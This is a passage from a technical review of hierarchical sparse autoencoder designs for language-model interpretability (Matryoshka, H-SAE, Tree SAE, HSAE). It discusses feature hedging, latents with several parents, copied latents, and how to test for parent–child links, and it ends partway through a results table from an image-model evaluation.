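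With joint parents, the child's component blends unevenly into the parents' latents. Suppose that puppies make up 10 per cent of dogs and 40 per cent of young animals, that most tokens concern neither, and that an early prefix has latents for the two parents but not for "puppy". If both parents have an activation of 1 whenever they apply, the error is lowest when the "dog" latent includes about 0.06 of the puppy component w and the "young animal" latent includes about 0.38. The reconstruction of a kitten would then also include about 0.38 of w, because a kitten is a young animal. The smaller parent is distorted more because the child makes up a larger share of its cases.

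To measure hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 latents and continued training. They checked how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions and with a copy of the SAE that trained for as long without new latents. In one case, the content of a new latent for style sheets in web pages came mainly from an older latent for the HTML attribute that links to them. Hedging was much worse in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, and persisted even at 65,536. The first block in Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment has 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was much worse.

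Chanin and colleagues' remedy is to give each prefix its own weight:

loss = β₁ |x − x̂₁|² + β₂ |x − x̂₂|² + … + β_n |x − x̂_n|²

This works because hedging makes a parent latent respond more strongly when its child is present, while absorption makes it respond less. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level almost cancelled both effects. On Gemma-2-2B, they used five levels and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step inwards. On feature splitting, sparse probing and the test that removes one class at a time, a constant of 0.75, which gives the innermost level a weight of 0.32, produced better results than equal weights or no nesting. It also kept absorption low. Spurious correlation removal worked better with higher constants, which they could not explain. Bussmann and colleagues had already tried weighting each level by the number of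 latents it adds, and found that both absorption and spurious correlation removal got worse.

Chanin and colleagues point out that no single weight can balance every pair of concepts, and they suggest learning a separate weight for each latent. Joint parents make the problem worse, because the right weight for "dog" and "puppy" may be wrong for "young animal" and "puppy", even if both parents are in the same block.

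### Do the same inner latents appear in every run?

If the levels reflect something in the language model, the inner latents should reappear when the SAE is trained again from a different random start. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should routinely measure this agreement between runs. They match the latents from two runs one to one, using the pairing with the highest average absolute cosine similarity, and report that average. For each SAE design, they chose the sparsity setting that gave the highest agreement.

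| Design | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Matryoshka | 0.63 | 0.58 |

On average, the nested dictionaries agreed less than the flat ones with similar sparsity rules. But these averages cover whole dictionaries, and the first block has only 3 per cent of the latents in the sizes that Bussmann and colleagues used. Song and colleagues also found that common latents recur more reliably than rare ones. In a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest group of latents to 0.96 for the most common. The inner latents of a nested dictionary are active most often, so they probably recur more reliably than the dictionary's average.

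Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Gemma-2-2B and measured how well separate runs agreed on the first latents in the dictionary, for prefixes of different lengths. On the early latents, their ordered SAE agreed more between runs than Matryoshka SAEs did, and it put matching latents in a more similar order. Over the whole dictionary it agreed less, falling behind the random-prefix version between 1,024 and 2,048 latents. A stricter ranking therefore seems to make the most important latents more stable and the rest less stable. For attributes, a stable order could simply reflect stable word frequencies in the training text.

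Martin-Linares and Ling trained a Matryoshka SAE seven times, each time selecting the inner latents that contributed most to the language model's predictions. They copied the encoder directions of those latents into the next run as a frozen core. The last two selections had 197 latents in common, but this doesn't show that latents recur across independent runs, because later runs were given the directions and didn't have to learn them. It does show that the directions remained useful when everything else was trained afresh. When they put random directions in the core instead, training drove the core's activity towards zero.

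## When does a tree-gated dictionary have to copy a latent?

A tree-gated dictionary has to copy a latent when no single parent is active everywhere that the latent's concept occurs. "Puppy" needs no copy, because "dog" is active on every puppy. "Red" needs copies if it is placed under types such as "apple" and "car", since neither is active on all red things. Putting "red" at the top level avoids this, because the gate does not restrict a latent with no parent. Designs differ in how strictly they enforce the tree, and some only encourage it.

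### How the designs attach children to parents

The H-SAE, which Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attaches a small SAE to every latent of an ordinary one. It follows the geometry of Park and colleagues, in which "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector that separates corgis from other dogs. The reconstruction is a sum over the active top-level latents j:

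x̂ = Σ [ z_j d_j + U_j g_j(V_j x) ]

The calculation has four steps.

1. The top-level encoder activates 32 latents, and each adds its activation z_j times its decoder direction d_j.
2. For each of these latents, a matrix V_j compresses the model's activation vector x into four or eight numbers.
3. The small SAE g_j, which has 16 or 64 sublatents, keeps only the strongest one.
4. A second matrix, U_j, turns the result back into a full-length vector.

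A latent's small SAE runs only when that latent is active, so a sublatent can contribute to the reconstruction only when its parent is active. Training minimises the error of the full reconstruction plus a tenth of the error of the top level alone, with penalties for dense activations and for overlap between top-level latents.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion Gemma 2-2B activations from Wikipedia articles in many languages. With the same number of top-level latents, the H-SAE reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE while using little extra compute, and it showed less absorption on the first-letter test. The reconstruction comparison somewhat favours the H-SAE, because it can sum 64 directions (32 top-level latents with one sublatent each), whereas the TopK SAE sums 32.

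In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) adapted this design as the HiSAE. It can keep several sublatents under each active parent, and repeating the same step could give any number of levels. They tested two levels, on image models rather than language models. Their example of a child is "red apple" under "apple", which ties a colour to a type.

The Tree SAE of Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, has a single dictionary divided into layers. Each latent has one parent in any earlier layer, or an imaginary root that is always active. If f is a latent's ordinary activation and f* its activation after gating, then

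f*_child(x) = f_child(x) if f*_parent(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

Since the parent's activation has passed through the same gate, a latent in the fourth layer may require all of its ancestors to be active. The loss is the prefix loss of Matryoshka SAEs, with one prefix ending at each layer. If every latent had the root as its parent, a Tree SAE would be a Matryoshka SAE with a separate sparsity setting for each layer.

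A gated latent can easily die, meaning that it stops firing, if its parent is rarely active or already explains its inputs well. Cao and colleagues therefore move dead children to new parents during training. A parent p's capacity, C_p, is the total loss over the inputs where p is active. If p has k_p children, each child's payoff is C_p / k_p, and the algorithm looks for numbers of children that maximize the smallest payoff. Suppose two parents have capacities of 12 and 4 and share four children. Giving them two each leads to payoffs of 6 and 2. Giving the first parent three and the second one leads to payoffs of 4 and 4, which is better because the smallest payoff is 4 instead of 2. Only children that have been inactive for more than 10 million tokens move. Halfway through training, all the latents that are still dead move to the root.

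Cao and colleagues tested the Tree SAE on GPT-2 Small, mostly with 24,576 latents. It did about as well as a Matryoshka SAE on absorption and feature splitting, slightly worse on composition, and better on reconstruction. It also learned more parent–child pairs in which both decoder directions were close to the direction of the child's concept. They added this condition because they found that activation coverage alone admits unrelated pairs.

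The HSAE of Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, has almost the same name as the H-SAE but works quite differently. It consists of four SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, and each one reconstructs the activation on its own. Every 5,000 training steps, each latent takes as its parent the latent on the level above whose encoder direction is most similar to its own. The 20 per cent of latents with the weakest matches get no parent, so the result is a forest of separate trees. No gate enforces the links. Instead, the loss has a penalty for each parent i:

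0.01 × | f_i d_i − Σ f_j d_j |², summed over its children j

This pushes the children's combined contribution towards the parent's. Training also randomly replaces some parents with the sum of their children, so that the reconstruction can use either.

In Gemma 2-2B, a parent in the HSAE was active on 77 per cent of its child's activations, compared with 66 per cent when Luo and colleagues trained the four SAEs separately and linked them afterwards. In Qwen3-4B, the figures were 35 and 31 per cent. The HSAE reconstructed activations about as well as the separate SAEs, and its largest level showed less absorption. On RAVEL, the attribute-swapping test, that level scored 0.654 and the separate SAE 0.661, so the forest did not help separate attributes.

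### Joint parents cost a link

The following argument is reasoning from the gating rules, not a published result. Suppose again that "dog" adds u, "young animal" adds v and puppies have a component w of their own. A gated "puppy" latent with the direction w can sit under "dog". On a puppy, "dog" is active, so the gate is open. "Young animal" is active too, from its own place in the tree, and the three latents add up to

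u + v + w

This is exactly what a dictionary with both links would produce. The sum would be the same if "puppy" sat under "young animal" instead. Either way, the dictionary needs only one "puppy" latent. It lacks only the second link, so a researcher who follows the original tree down from "young animal" will find kittens and calves but not puppies.

Which parent link survives is partly chance. In a Tree SAE, a latent usually has a parent before it learns a concept, and the reallocation rule depends only on the parents' losses. A free latent under either "dog" or "young animal" may learn "puppy", and it stays under that parent if it fires regularly.

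The choice of parent matters more when some parents fire less reliably than others. If the "dog" latent fires on only 90 per cent of puppies and "young animal" fires on all of them, a "puppy" latent under "dog" cannot fire on the other 10 per cent. A second copy under "young animal" could fill that gap, but moving the original there would do so without using an extra latent.

The gate also protects one parent from absorption more than the other. If "puppy" takes over the content of "dog", the "dog" latent must still be active to open the gate, so three latents stay active. If "puppy" takes over the content of "young animal", the "young animal" latent can switch off, leaving two active. The sparsity rule therefore favours absorbing the parent that the tree leaves out.

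As in a Matryoshka SAE, the reconstruction loss counteracts this only if "young animal" is in an earlier layer than "puppy". If it is, switching off "young animal" in a two-layer Tree SAE adds 1 to the loss on every puppy. The H-SAE weights the top level's error by only 0.1, so the same change adds 0.1.

The HSAE adds a small penalty for a missing link. Suppose its first level has "dog" and "young animal", and its second level represents a puppy with a single latent that contributes u + v + w, placed under "dog". The penalty for "dog" is 0.01 × |v + w|², or 0.02. The penalty for "young animal" is 0.01 × |v|², or 0.01, because none of its children is active. If the second level instead uses two latents, with u + w under "dog" and v under "young animal", the total penalty falls from 0.03 to 0.01, but one more latent is active. So even a soft tree slightly favours dividing a child between its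 parents, although the sparsity penalty may well outweigh such a small reduction.

### Alternative parents need a common ancestor or copies

"Red" behaves differently because no single type is always present with it. If "red" sits under "apple", the gate blocks it on every red car, and the reconstruction lacks the car's colour. The dictionary can then either put a copy of "red" under "car" and each other type, or move "red" to the top of the tree. At the top, it can be active with any type, but the tree no longer shows which kinds of things can be red.

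A third option is sometimes to put the latent under a broader parent. If the dictionary has a "physical object" latent that is active on apples, cars and everything else that can be red, then "red" can sit under it without a copy. In general, a gated latent needs only one place if some latent above it covers all its occurrences. Otherwise it needs at least as many places as the smallest set of parents that together cover them. A place at the top always works because the root covers everything. For "French", it is hard to think of a useful concept narrower than the root that includes people, wines and cities.

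If "red" has copies under two overlapping parents, such as "dog" and "young animal", both gates are open on a red puppy. The reconstruction needs only one red component, so either the two copies must share it or one of them must stay inactive. A researcher who examines only the copy under "dog" may then see it fire weakly, or not at all, on some red dogs.

A dictionary may also copy a value under only a few categories. With the uneven type frequencies used earlier, copies of "red" under the three most common types would cover 63 per cent of red entities. Covering the other 37 per cent would require more copies or a general "red" at the top of the tree. If the dictionary has both, the copies are largely redundant, unless red apples differ from red cars in some further way.

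Copies can be an advantage when a model represents an attribute differently under different parents. For example, red hair is closer to orange than a red fire engine is, and a model may represent the two reds with different directions. Separate latents under "hair" and "vehicle" can each have the right direction, while a single "red" latent can only have an average of the two. A copy is therefore wasteful only if it has the same direction as the other copies.

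The HSAE has no gate, so it doesn't have to copy latents. Even if the parent of "red" is "fruit", "red" can still fire on a car. Doing so raises the penalty for "fruit" by 0.01 if "red" contributes a vector of length one. "Red" could also be one of the 20 per cent of latents that have no parent.

However, the HSAE does store copies of latents from one level to the next. Each of its four SAEs must reconstruct the whole activation, so a common colour needs a latent on every level. Each level has twice as many latents as the one above, and 80 per cent of them have parents, so there are 1.6 children per parent on average. The penalty on a parent with only one child is zero when their contributions are equal, so training pushes the two towards being the same latent. These copies would arise even if the concepts formed a perfect tree, so they don't result from concepts having several parents or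 facets.

### Counting the copies

In the running example of ten types, eight colours, three sizes and three sentiments, a dictionary with type at the top and the other three attributes beneath each type needs

10 + 10 × (8 + 3 + 3) = 150 latents

A strict chain puts colour beneath type, size beneath colour and sentiment beneath size, and needs

10 + 10 × 8 + 10 × 8 × 3 + 10 × 8 × 3 × 3 = 10 + 80 + 240 + 720 = 1,050 latents

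With all the values at the top, 24 are enough. The table compares these with three other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Latents | Latents for "red" | Active per entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values at the top | 24 | 1 | 4 |
| Size at the top, the other attributes beneath each size | 3 + 3 × 21 = 66 | 3 | 4 |
| Type at the top, the other attributes beneath each type | 150 | 10 | 4 |
| Type at the top, one combined sublatent for the rest | 10 + 10 × 72 = 730 | 90 | 2 |
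| Chain: size, sentiment, colour, type | 3 + 9 + 72 + 720 = 804 | 9 | 4 |
| Chain: type, colour, size, sentiment | 1,050 | 10 | 4 |

Most of the larger dictionaries are no sparser, since they also activate four latents per entity. The dictionary needs more than twice as many latents with type at the top as with size at the top, even though types look like the more natural broad categories. In the chain that starts with type, copying is worst at the bottom, with 80 latents for "small" and 240 for "positive".

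The 150-latent arrangement requires three children of the same parent, one each for colour, size and sentiment, to be active at once. A Tree SAE allows this, and so does a HiSAE that keeps three sublatents. The H-SAE does not, because it keeps only one sublatent per parent. With type at the top, its sublatents would have to represent combinations such as "red, small and positive", which gives the 730 latents in the table. Each type would need 72 sublatents, more than the 64 in the largest version that Muchane and colleagues trained. The combinations also vary in at least nine dimensions (seven for colour, one for size and one for sentiment), while each small SAE works in at most eight. An H-SAE can still represent the example exactly, but only by putting the attributes at the top level, where up to 32 latents can be active together.

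The gap widens quickly as the vocabulary grows. With 1,000 categories and 1,000 attribute values that apply to all of them, a dictionary that puts everything at the top level needs 2,000 latents, and one that copies the values beneath each category needs 1,001,000. Real attributes apply to fewer categories, but even if only one combination in a hundred occurred, the second dictionary would need 11,000 latents.

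Training a Tree SAE doesn't have to produce copied latents. As in a nested dictionary, the loss favours putting common attribute values in the first layer as long as that layer has room.

The reallocation rule probably encourages copying for values that have no latent in the first layer. If purple has none, every type with purple members has leftover error, which adds to the type's capacity, so the type gets more children. A child under "car" can fire only on cars, so the most it can learn is "purple car". The root is also a candidate parent, and its capacity includes the loss on every input. In the two-layer version at an L0 of 32, 26 first-layer latents are active on each token, so by the payoff rule the root should get about one in 27 of the second-layer latents, or 4 per cent. Those latents can fire with any type, but there are few of them until the remaining dead latents join them halfway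 through training.

### Copies in trained dictionaries

None of these papers searches for copies by comparing decoder directions in different branches. Cao and colleagues' composition measure provides some indirect evidence. Like Bussmann and colleagues' measure, it averages each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent. In the 150-latent dictionary, 140 latents would have exact copies, so the average would be at least 0.93. The Tree SAE's average was substantially lower than a TopK SAE's and only slightly higher than a Matryoshka SAE's, so widespread exact copying seems unlikely. The measure could still miss copies whose directions include something specific to their branch. If "red apple" and "red car" each combine a shared red component with an equally strong component of their own, their cosine similarity is only 0.5.

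The published examples include several possible copies. Under a latent for airports, Muchane and colleagues found one sublatent for US airports and another for airport size. Nationality and size apply to many other things, so a tree that places them under airports probably has to store them elsewhere too. However, the sublatent for US airports may encode facts about particular American airports, in which case it isn't just a copy of "American".

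They also trained a small H-SAE on Gemma's unembeddings. One top-level latent responded most strongly to job titles such as "Officer" and "Engineer", and "Presidents" was among the top words for one of its sublatents. Another top-level latent represented chairmen and chief executives, with a sublatent for "President" in various spellings. This looks like one concept in two branches, although the first sublatent also responded to unrelated words such as "Blogger". A president is both an office-holder and the head of an organisation, so the two parents are arguably joint, and a single sublatent would have been enough.

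In the same experiment, the strongest top-level latent for the token "puppy" stood for dogs. Much weaker ones stood for other animals, such as pigs and goats, and for the word "boy". None of the latents shown clearly matches "young animal", so the example doesn't show how the H-SAE handles the second parent.

Two attributes cross in one of the HSAE's trees. Luo and colleagues found a broad latent for time that divides into a daily timescale and a longer one. The latents beneath the daily one are for "today" and "tonight", the unit "day", and parts of the day. Those beneath the longer one are for adverbs and units such as "week". The distinction between adverbs and units appears in both branches because the tree divides time by length first. The tree could instead have separated adverbs from units first, with the two timescales beneath each. The latents may not be copies, since "today" and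 "week" have little in common beyond time. But no latent in the tree groups the adverbs of both timescales.

Language is another attribute that combines with almost everything, and flat SAEs copy concepts across languages too. For example, an SAE may have one latent for English full stops and another for French ones. To measure this, Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight most active latents on the last token of each version. They reported that the English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 latents in the H-SAE and 3.1 in a flat SAE, while the French and Spanish versions shared 5.1 and 4.4. The hierarchy therefore reduced these copies a little. The test probably reflects the top level more than the sublatents, which are often only weakly active, so it could have missed copies beneath different parents.

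Copied latents would be fairly simple to search for directly. In a Tree SAE, we could list all pairs of latents that have different parents but nearly the same decoder direction, then check whether they fire on different tokens that share an attribute. In an H-SAE, we would first have to map the sublatents' directions back to the full activation space, because each small SAE has its own coordinates. The summed activations of a group of such latents should be a good detector for the whole attribute. If they are, the gate has split one concept across the group.

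### Do siblings exclude one another?

Cao and colleagues report that children of the same parent are rarely active together. The average co-activation rate rises from about 1 per cent at an L0 of 32 to just under 3 per cent at an L0 of 80. They take this as a sign of diversity, reasoning that latents that often fire together would represent the same concept. The low rate could also suggest that the children are exclusive subtypes, like breeds of dog, rather than independent attributes such as colour and size.

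Sparsity alone could produce rates this low. In the two-layer Tree SAE at an L0 of 32, each token activates 26 of the 6,144 first-layer latents and 6 of the 18,432 in the second layer. As a rough estimate, if every first-layer latent has three children, an active parent has an average of 6/26 = 0.23 active children, so each child fires on about 7.7 per cent of its parent's tokens. If siblings fired independently, two of them would be active together on 0.6 per cent of the parent's tokens, or on 7.7 per cent of the tokens where a particular one of them is active. The reported rate of 1.3 per cent lies between these two figures, and the right comparison depends on how the rate is defined. At an L0 of 80, the same estimate gives 0.3 and 5.3 per cent, and the reported rate is 2.7 per cent.

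The average can be low even when children always fire in groups. In the 150-latent dictionary, "dog" has 14 children, and every dog activates exactly three of them. The 14 children form 91 pairs, and each dog activates three of those pairs, so the average pair is active on 3/91, or 3.3 per cent, of the dogs. That is close to the reported rates, even though colour, size and sentiment are independent and each dog has all three.

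It would be more informative to look at each pair of siblings a and b separately and calculate

P(a and b | parent) / [P(a | parent) × P(b | parent)]

The ratio is 0 for exclusive siblings and 1 for independent ones. In the running example, 34 of the 91 pairs have a ratio of 0 because they are two values of the same attribute, and the other 57 have a ratio of 1. Exclusive subtypes would give 0 for every pair. A mixture of 0s and 1s would suggest that the parent has several attributes, and the pairs with a ratio of 0 would show which values belong to the same attribute. In real data, the ratio for independent attributes would fall below 1, because the sparsity rule makes latents compete for a limited number of places.

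The other two designs can't settle the question either. Siblings in an H-SAE never fire together, because only one sublatent per parent can fire at a time. In the HSAE, siblings fired together no more often than in the separately trained SAEs, which Luo and colleagues attribute to the sparsity penalty.

### What the designers say about the limits

Cao and colleagues do not discuss concepts with several parents. They describe dead latents as a limitation of the Tree SAE, which has more of them than other SAEs, and they blame its rigid structure. They don't expect better allocation to solve the problem, and they suggest a soft gate instead.

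Some of the dead latents may come from the training settings and not from the tree. SAEs often have an extra loss term that revives dead latents by training them on the remaining reconstruction error. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used this term only for the first layer because that improved reconstruction, though it left more latents dead. However, moving the remaining dead latents to the root improved reconstruction and left fewer of them dead, so at least some were useful once the gate no longer restricted them. Those latents may have represented attributes with no single parent, but the result fits equally well if they had been placed under the wrong parent.

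Muchane and colleagues report that well under 1 per cent of latents died in their H-SAEs, so a hard gate does not always cause latents to die. Their small SAEs always keep one sublatent when the parent is active, even if the sublatent's activation is close to zero, which gives the sublatents more chances to learn. They mention as limitations that some latents are hard to interpret and that reconstruction is still far from perfect, but they don't mention the restriction to one parent.

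Luo and colleagues come closest to addressing this question. They leave a fifth of the latents without parents because they think not all concepts fit a hierarchy. To test this, they predicted that a parent is active whenever at least one of its children is, and counted the mismatches. The average was 21.3 with the partial forest and 24.0 when every latent had to have a parent. Some increase was likely anyway, because the full tree also counts the links with the weakest similarity. A latent that matches every possible parent weakly could also be either a facet value or just an unusual concept. "Puppy" would probably match "dog" well and get a parent, and its missing link to "young animal" would go unnoticed.

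In Gemma's HSAE, a parent is also inactive in 23 per cent of the cases where its child is active, on average. Luo and colleagues leave open whether such mismatches come from their method or from activations that are not hierarchical. Alternative parents would produce them, because a latent for "red" under "fruit" would fire without its parent on every red car. Absorption would also produce them. We could tell the two apart by checking whether another latent on the parent's level is regularly active when the parent is missing. If "vehicle" is active in most of these cases, "red" has a second parent. If no category latent is, absorption or noise is the more likely explanation.

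## How can a real second parent be told from a chance co-activation?

Co-activation alone can't establish that a latent has a second parent. One latent may be active almost everywhere another is because it represents a broader concept, but also because it fires on a large share of all text, responds weakly to unrelated words, duplicates the true parent, or is a grandparent. Researchers can rule out most of these other explanations by checking how strongly the proposed parent fires and how it overlaps with the other parents. The usual tests look for parents that are active whenever the child is, so they mostly miss alternative parents such as "fruit" and "vehicle" for "red".

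### How researchers find parents

Most dictionaries don't record which latents are parents of which, so researchers infer the links from activations. The simplest measure is activation coverage, the share of a child's activations on which the proposed parent is also active. The two latents count as parent and child if the coverage passes a threshold, such as 0.9.

Masked cosine similarity (MCS) also takes the strength of the activations into account. It uses only the tokens where c is active and compares the activations of the two latents on them:

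MCS = Σ f_p(x) f_c(x) / √[ Σ f_p(x)² × Σ f_c(x)² ]

The original version, as Bussmann and colleagues describe it, repeats the calculation on the tokens where p is active and keeps the larger result, so it can't show which latent is the parent. For their viewer of latents in a small story-writing model, they kept only the tokens where the proposed child is active, multiplied the result by the child's largest activation divided by the parent's, and set the threshold at 0.6.

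The program starts from a latent in one SAE, finds every latent in the next larger SAE that passes the threshold, and repeats the search from each of those. The viewer keeps only each latent's strongest link, so it hides any second parents. Bussmann and colleagues don't report how many there were.

Some of the hidden parents may be alternatives. If activations are only ever 0 or 1, MCS is the square root of coverage, so a threshold of 0.6 corresponds to a coverage of just 0.36. If 40 per cent of red things are fruit and the other 60 per cent are vehicles, "red" scores 0.63 with "fruit" and 0.77 with "vehicle" and passes with both. It could not pass with three such categories. Parents that are never active together have orthogonal activations, so their squared scores add up to at most 1, and three scores above 0.6 would exceed that. (The scaling by largest activations can loosen this limit.)

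Cao and colleagues compared four versions of MCS on their Tree SAEs. The versions used either activation strengths or only whether each latent was active, each with and without the scaling. The on-or-off version without scaling yielded the most pairs that passed the researchers' own test of hierarchy, and the version with both strengths and scaling yielded the fewest. The best version is the square root of coverage, so it ranks possible parents in the same order as coverage does.

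### Where false parents come from

A latent that fires on much of the text will cover many others by chance. If it is active on 20 per cent of tokens, independently of everything else, its expected coverage of any child is 0.2. We can correct for this by dividing coverage by the parent's frequency. A "dog" latent active on 0.1 per cent of tokens and 95 per cent of corgis has a ratio of 950, while the ratio for a latent active on 20 per cent of tokens is at most 5.

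Coverage also counts weak, stray activations in full, because it treats anything above zero as active. Suppose a latent for times and dates usually activates at about 10 but also at about 0.5 on political words. Its coverage of a latent for political parties could then be 1. MCS doesn't solve this problem, because a cosine ignores overall strength. It would also be close to 1 if both latents had steady activations on those words. A better check compares the parent's average activation on the child's tokens with its average wherever it is active. Here the ratio would be 0.05 or a little more.

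Near-copies and grandparents are harder to catch because they really are related to the child. If a dictionary has two "dog" latents that fire on almost the same tokens, "corgi" appears to have two parents. A simple chain has the same effect. Every corgi is a dog and every dog is an animal, so

P(dog | corgi) = 1, P(animal | corgi) = 1 and P(dog and animal | corgi) = 1

We would expect the same figures for "puppy" with "dog" and "young animal". To tell these cases apart, we have to compare the proposed parents with each other. "Animal" is active on every dog, so it is an ancestor that "corgi" already has through "dog". If two proposed parents are near-copies, each is active on nearly all the inputs that activate the other. If puppies make up 10 per cent of dogs and 40 per cent of young animals, then P(young animal | dog) is 0.1 and P(dog | young animal) is 0.4. Neither parent implies the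 other, so "puppy" needs both links.

The usual way to remove grandparents is transitive reduction, which deletes a direct link wherever a longer path connects the same two latents. It can fail when coverage is close to the threshold. For example, "animal" might be active on 95 per cent of corgis but only 88 per cent of all dogs, because latents for some other breeds have absorbed it. With a threshold of 0.9, "corgi" is linked to both "dog" and "animal", but "dog" is not linked to "animal". Transitive reduction then leaves "animal" as a false second parent of "corgi", because there is no longer path through "dog".

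### Two misleading parents in the Tree SAE

Cao and colleagues found examples of the first two problems in their own dictionaries. Latent 3098 in a four-layer Tree SAE is active on 20 per cent of test tokens, but they could not identify a meaning from those tokens. Its decoder direction is close to the first principal component of the activations. Even so, most of the interpretable latents they considered as its children had perfect coverage.

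They attribute this to how often latent 3098 fires, but frequency alone would give a coverage of only about 0.2. The tree may be part of the reason, because a Tree SAE tends to give more children to parents whose tokens have a large total loss, and its gate ensures that each assigned parent covers its children perfectly.

Latent 1343, in a two-layer Tree SAE, fires mainly on expressions of time such as "weekdays", "today" and "morning". The coverage test identified three children for it. Two fire on more specific expressions of time, but the third, latent 15275, fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat". Its coverage is perfect, but latent 1343 is only weakly active where it fires. This link came from the coverage test, not the tree's own assignments.

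False parents also occur outside trees. In a Matryoshka SAE, one of two proposed children with coverage of about 0.98 or more was unrelated to its proposed parent. In a TopK SAE, all five children examined for one parent were related to it. These are selected examples, so we can't use them to estimate how common false parents are.

### The reconstruction condition

As a remedy, Cao and colleagues require both latents to help build the child's concept. If d* is the true direction of that concept, d_c the child's decoder direction and d_p the parent's, all of length one, the reconstruction score is

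S = min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

A parent unrelated to the child has a low dot product with d* and therefore a low score. Latent 1343 scored well with its two time-related children and much worse with the political one. For the ten latents that latent 3098 covered best, the direction of latent 3098 ranked only within the top 20,000 of the dictionary's 24,576 latents by similarity to d*.

We don't know d*, so Cao and colleagues estimate it with the weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to separate the tokens where the child is active from all others. The child's own encoder direction would be easier to obtain, but they show that training pushes it towards d_c − k d_p, where k is d_c · d_p. This vector is orthogonal to d_p, so using it would make every parent look unrelated to the child.

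Comparing decoder directions can't replace a probe. Among pairs with perfect coverage, the absolute cosine similarity between the parent's and child's directions averaged only 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Some of those pairs were probably false, but a real child can also be orthogonal to its parent if its direction adds only what the parent's leaves out.

The probe learns from the child latent's activations, so if the latent misses some puppies or fires on other things, d* will be wrong too. d* also depends on which other tokens are in the data. Suppose again that "dog" adds u, "young animal" adds v and "puppy" adds w, all orthogonal and of length one. If the other tokens contain no animals, the probe with the widest margin points along u + v + w, and each of the three latents has a cosine of 0.58 with it. If they include adult dogs and kittens, the probe points along u +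 v + 2w. The cosine then falls to 0.41 for both parents and rises to 0.82 for "puppy", although the concepts haven't changed.

The condition doesn't remove grandparents or near-copies. If "corgi" is the sum of an animal component, a dog component and a corgi component, "animal" contributes as much to d* as "dog" does. A near-copy of "dog" has almost the same direction as "dog", so it passes too. In their larger comparison, Cao and colleagues accept a pair only if both directions are among the five dictionary directions closest to the probe. If a child has two real parents, a grandparent and a few near-copies, the grandparent and near-copies could take enough of those five places to exclude a real parent.

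Coverage is also necessary. Latent 4002 fires on "Mon" and "Poly" as numerical prefixes. It ranked second in similarity to the probe for "Monday", one of the time-related children, while the real parent, latent 1343, ranked third. The reconstruction condition alone would have favoured the prefix latent, which shares only a string of letters with the child.

Their argument for why a Tree SAE should satisfy the condition compares two losses. Write S_p and S_c for the dot products of the parent and child directions with d*. If the two directions are orthogonal and the activations are optimal, the ordinary error is 1 − S_p² − S_c², which is zero even for an unrelated parent, as long as S_c is 1. With a prefix loss, which also requires the parent's layer to reconstruct the input by itself, the total is

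2 − 2S_p² − S_c²

An unrelated parent now gets a penalty of 1. But the penalty is lowest when S_p is 1, which means the parent has learned the child's concept and the child adds nothing. A parent with many children can't match them all, which should limit this, but the proof covers only one child. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the trees they trained still contain pairs that fail the condition.

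### A test on image data

Grandien and colleagues ran the broadest evaluation so far, using only images. They drew their requirements for a hierarchy from research on semantic networks and taxonomies and from earlier SAE work.

| Requirement | How they measure it |
|---|---|
| Each latent stands for an understandable concept | Average similarity of the images that activate it, weighted by activation |
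| A child is more specific than its parent | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Children of the same parent resemble one another | Average similarity between the images that activate them most |
| An active child comes with an active parent | Activation coverage |
| The parent is at least as active as the child | How often this is true when both are active |
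| An active parent usually comes with an active child | Probability that at least one child is active, given the parent |
| Parent and child activations rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its most active child |

Grandien and colleagues' definition of a hierarchy allows a latent to have several parents, but they don't report how many latents do. Each of their measures covers a single latent, a single link, or one parent with its children, so none compares the parents of the same child.

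They trained SAEs with about 6,100 latents on three image representations. Two came from the image encoders CLIP and DINOv2, and the third from a middle-to-late layer of the multimodal model Gemma 4 E2B as it processed images without text. For each of the two encoders, they built the graph from 500,000 images and evaluated it on another 500,000. They linked two latents if coverage, weighted toward the child's stronger activations, was at least 0.9.

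Several steps in their procedure remove false parents. They keep only the 64 most active latents for each image, which eliminates many weak activations. They drop latents that are active on fewer than 20 images, latents with at least 5 per cent of the dictionary as children, and top-level latents with fewer than five descendants. Transitive reduction then removes grandparents from each latent's list of parents. No step merges near-copies.

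The comparison covered six designs. The first three were a TopK SAE, the nested dictionary of Bussmann and colleagues, and the H-SAE. The fourth, a nested-sparsity SAE, must reconstruct the input with several different numbers of active latents. The fifth, an EWG-SAE, divides its latents into non-nested groups, each with its own sparsity penalty. The sixth, an MP-SAE, selects latents one at a time, each to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed. On CLIP and DINOv2, the MP-SAE produced an empty graph, probably because selecting latents this way makes related ones less likely to fire together.

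The average number of parents per child is the number of links divided by the number of latents below the top level. The first two columns of figures are for CLIP.

| Design | Latents in graph | Links | Parents per child, CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3,011 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2,641 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Nested dictionary | 1,012 | 1,683 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
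| Nested sparsity | 3,341 | 6,170 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 5,776 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

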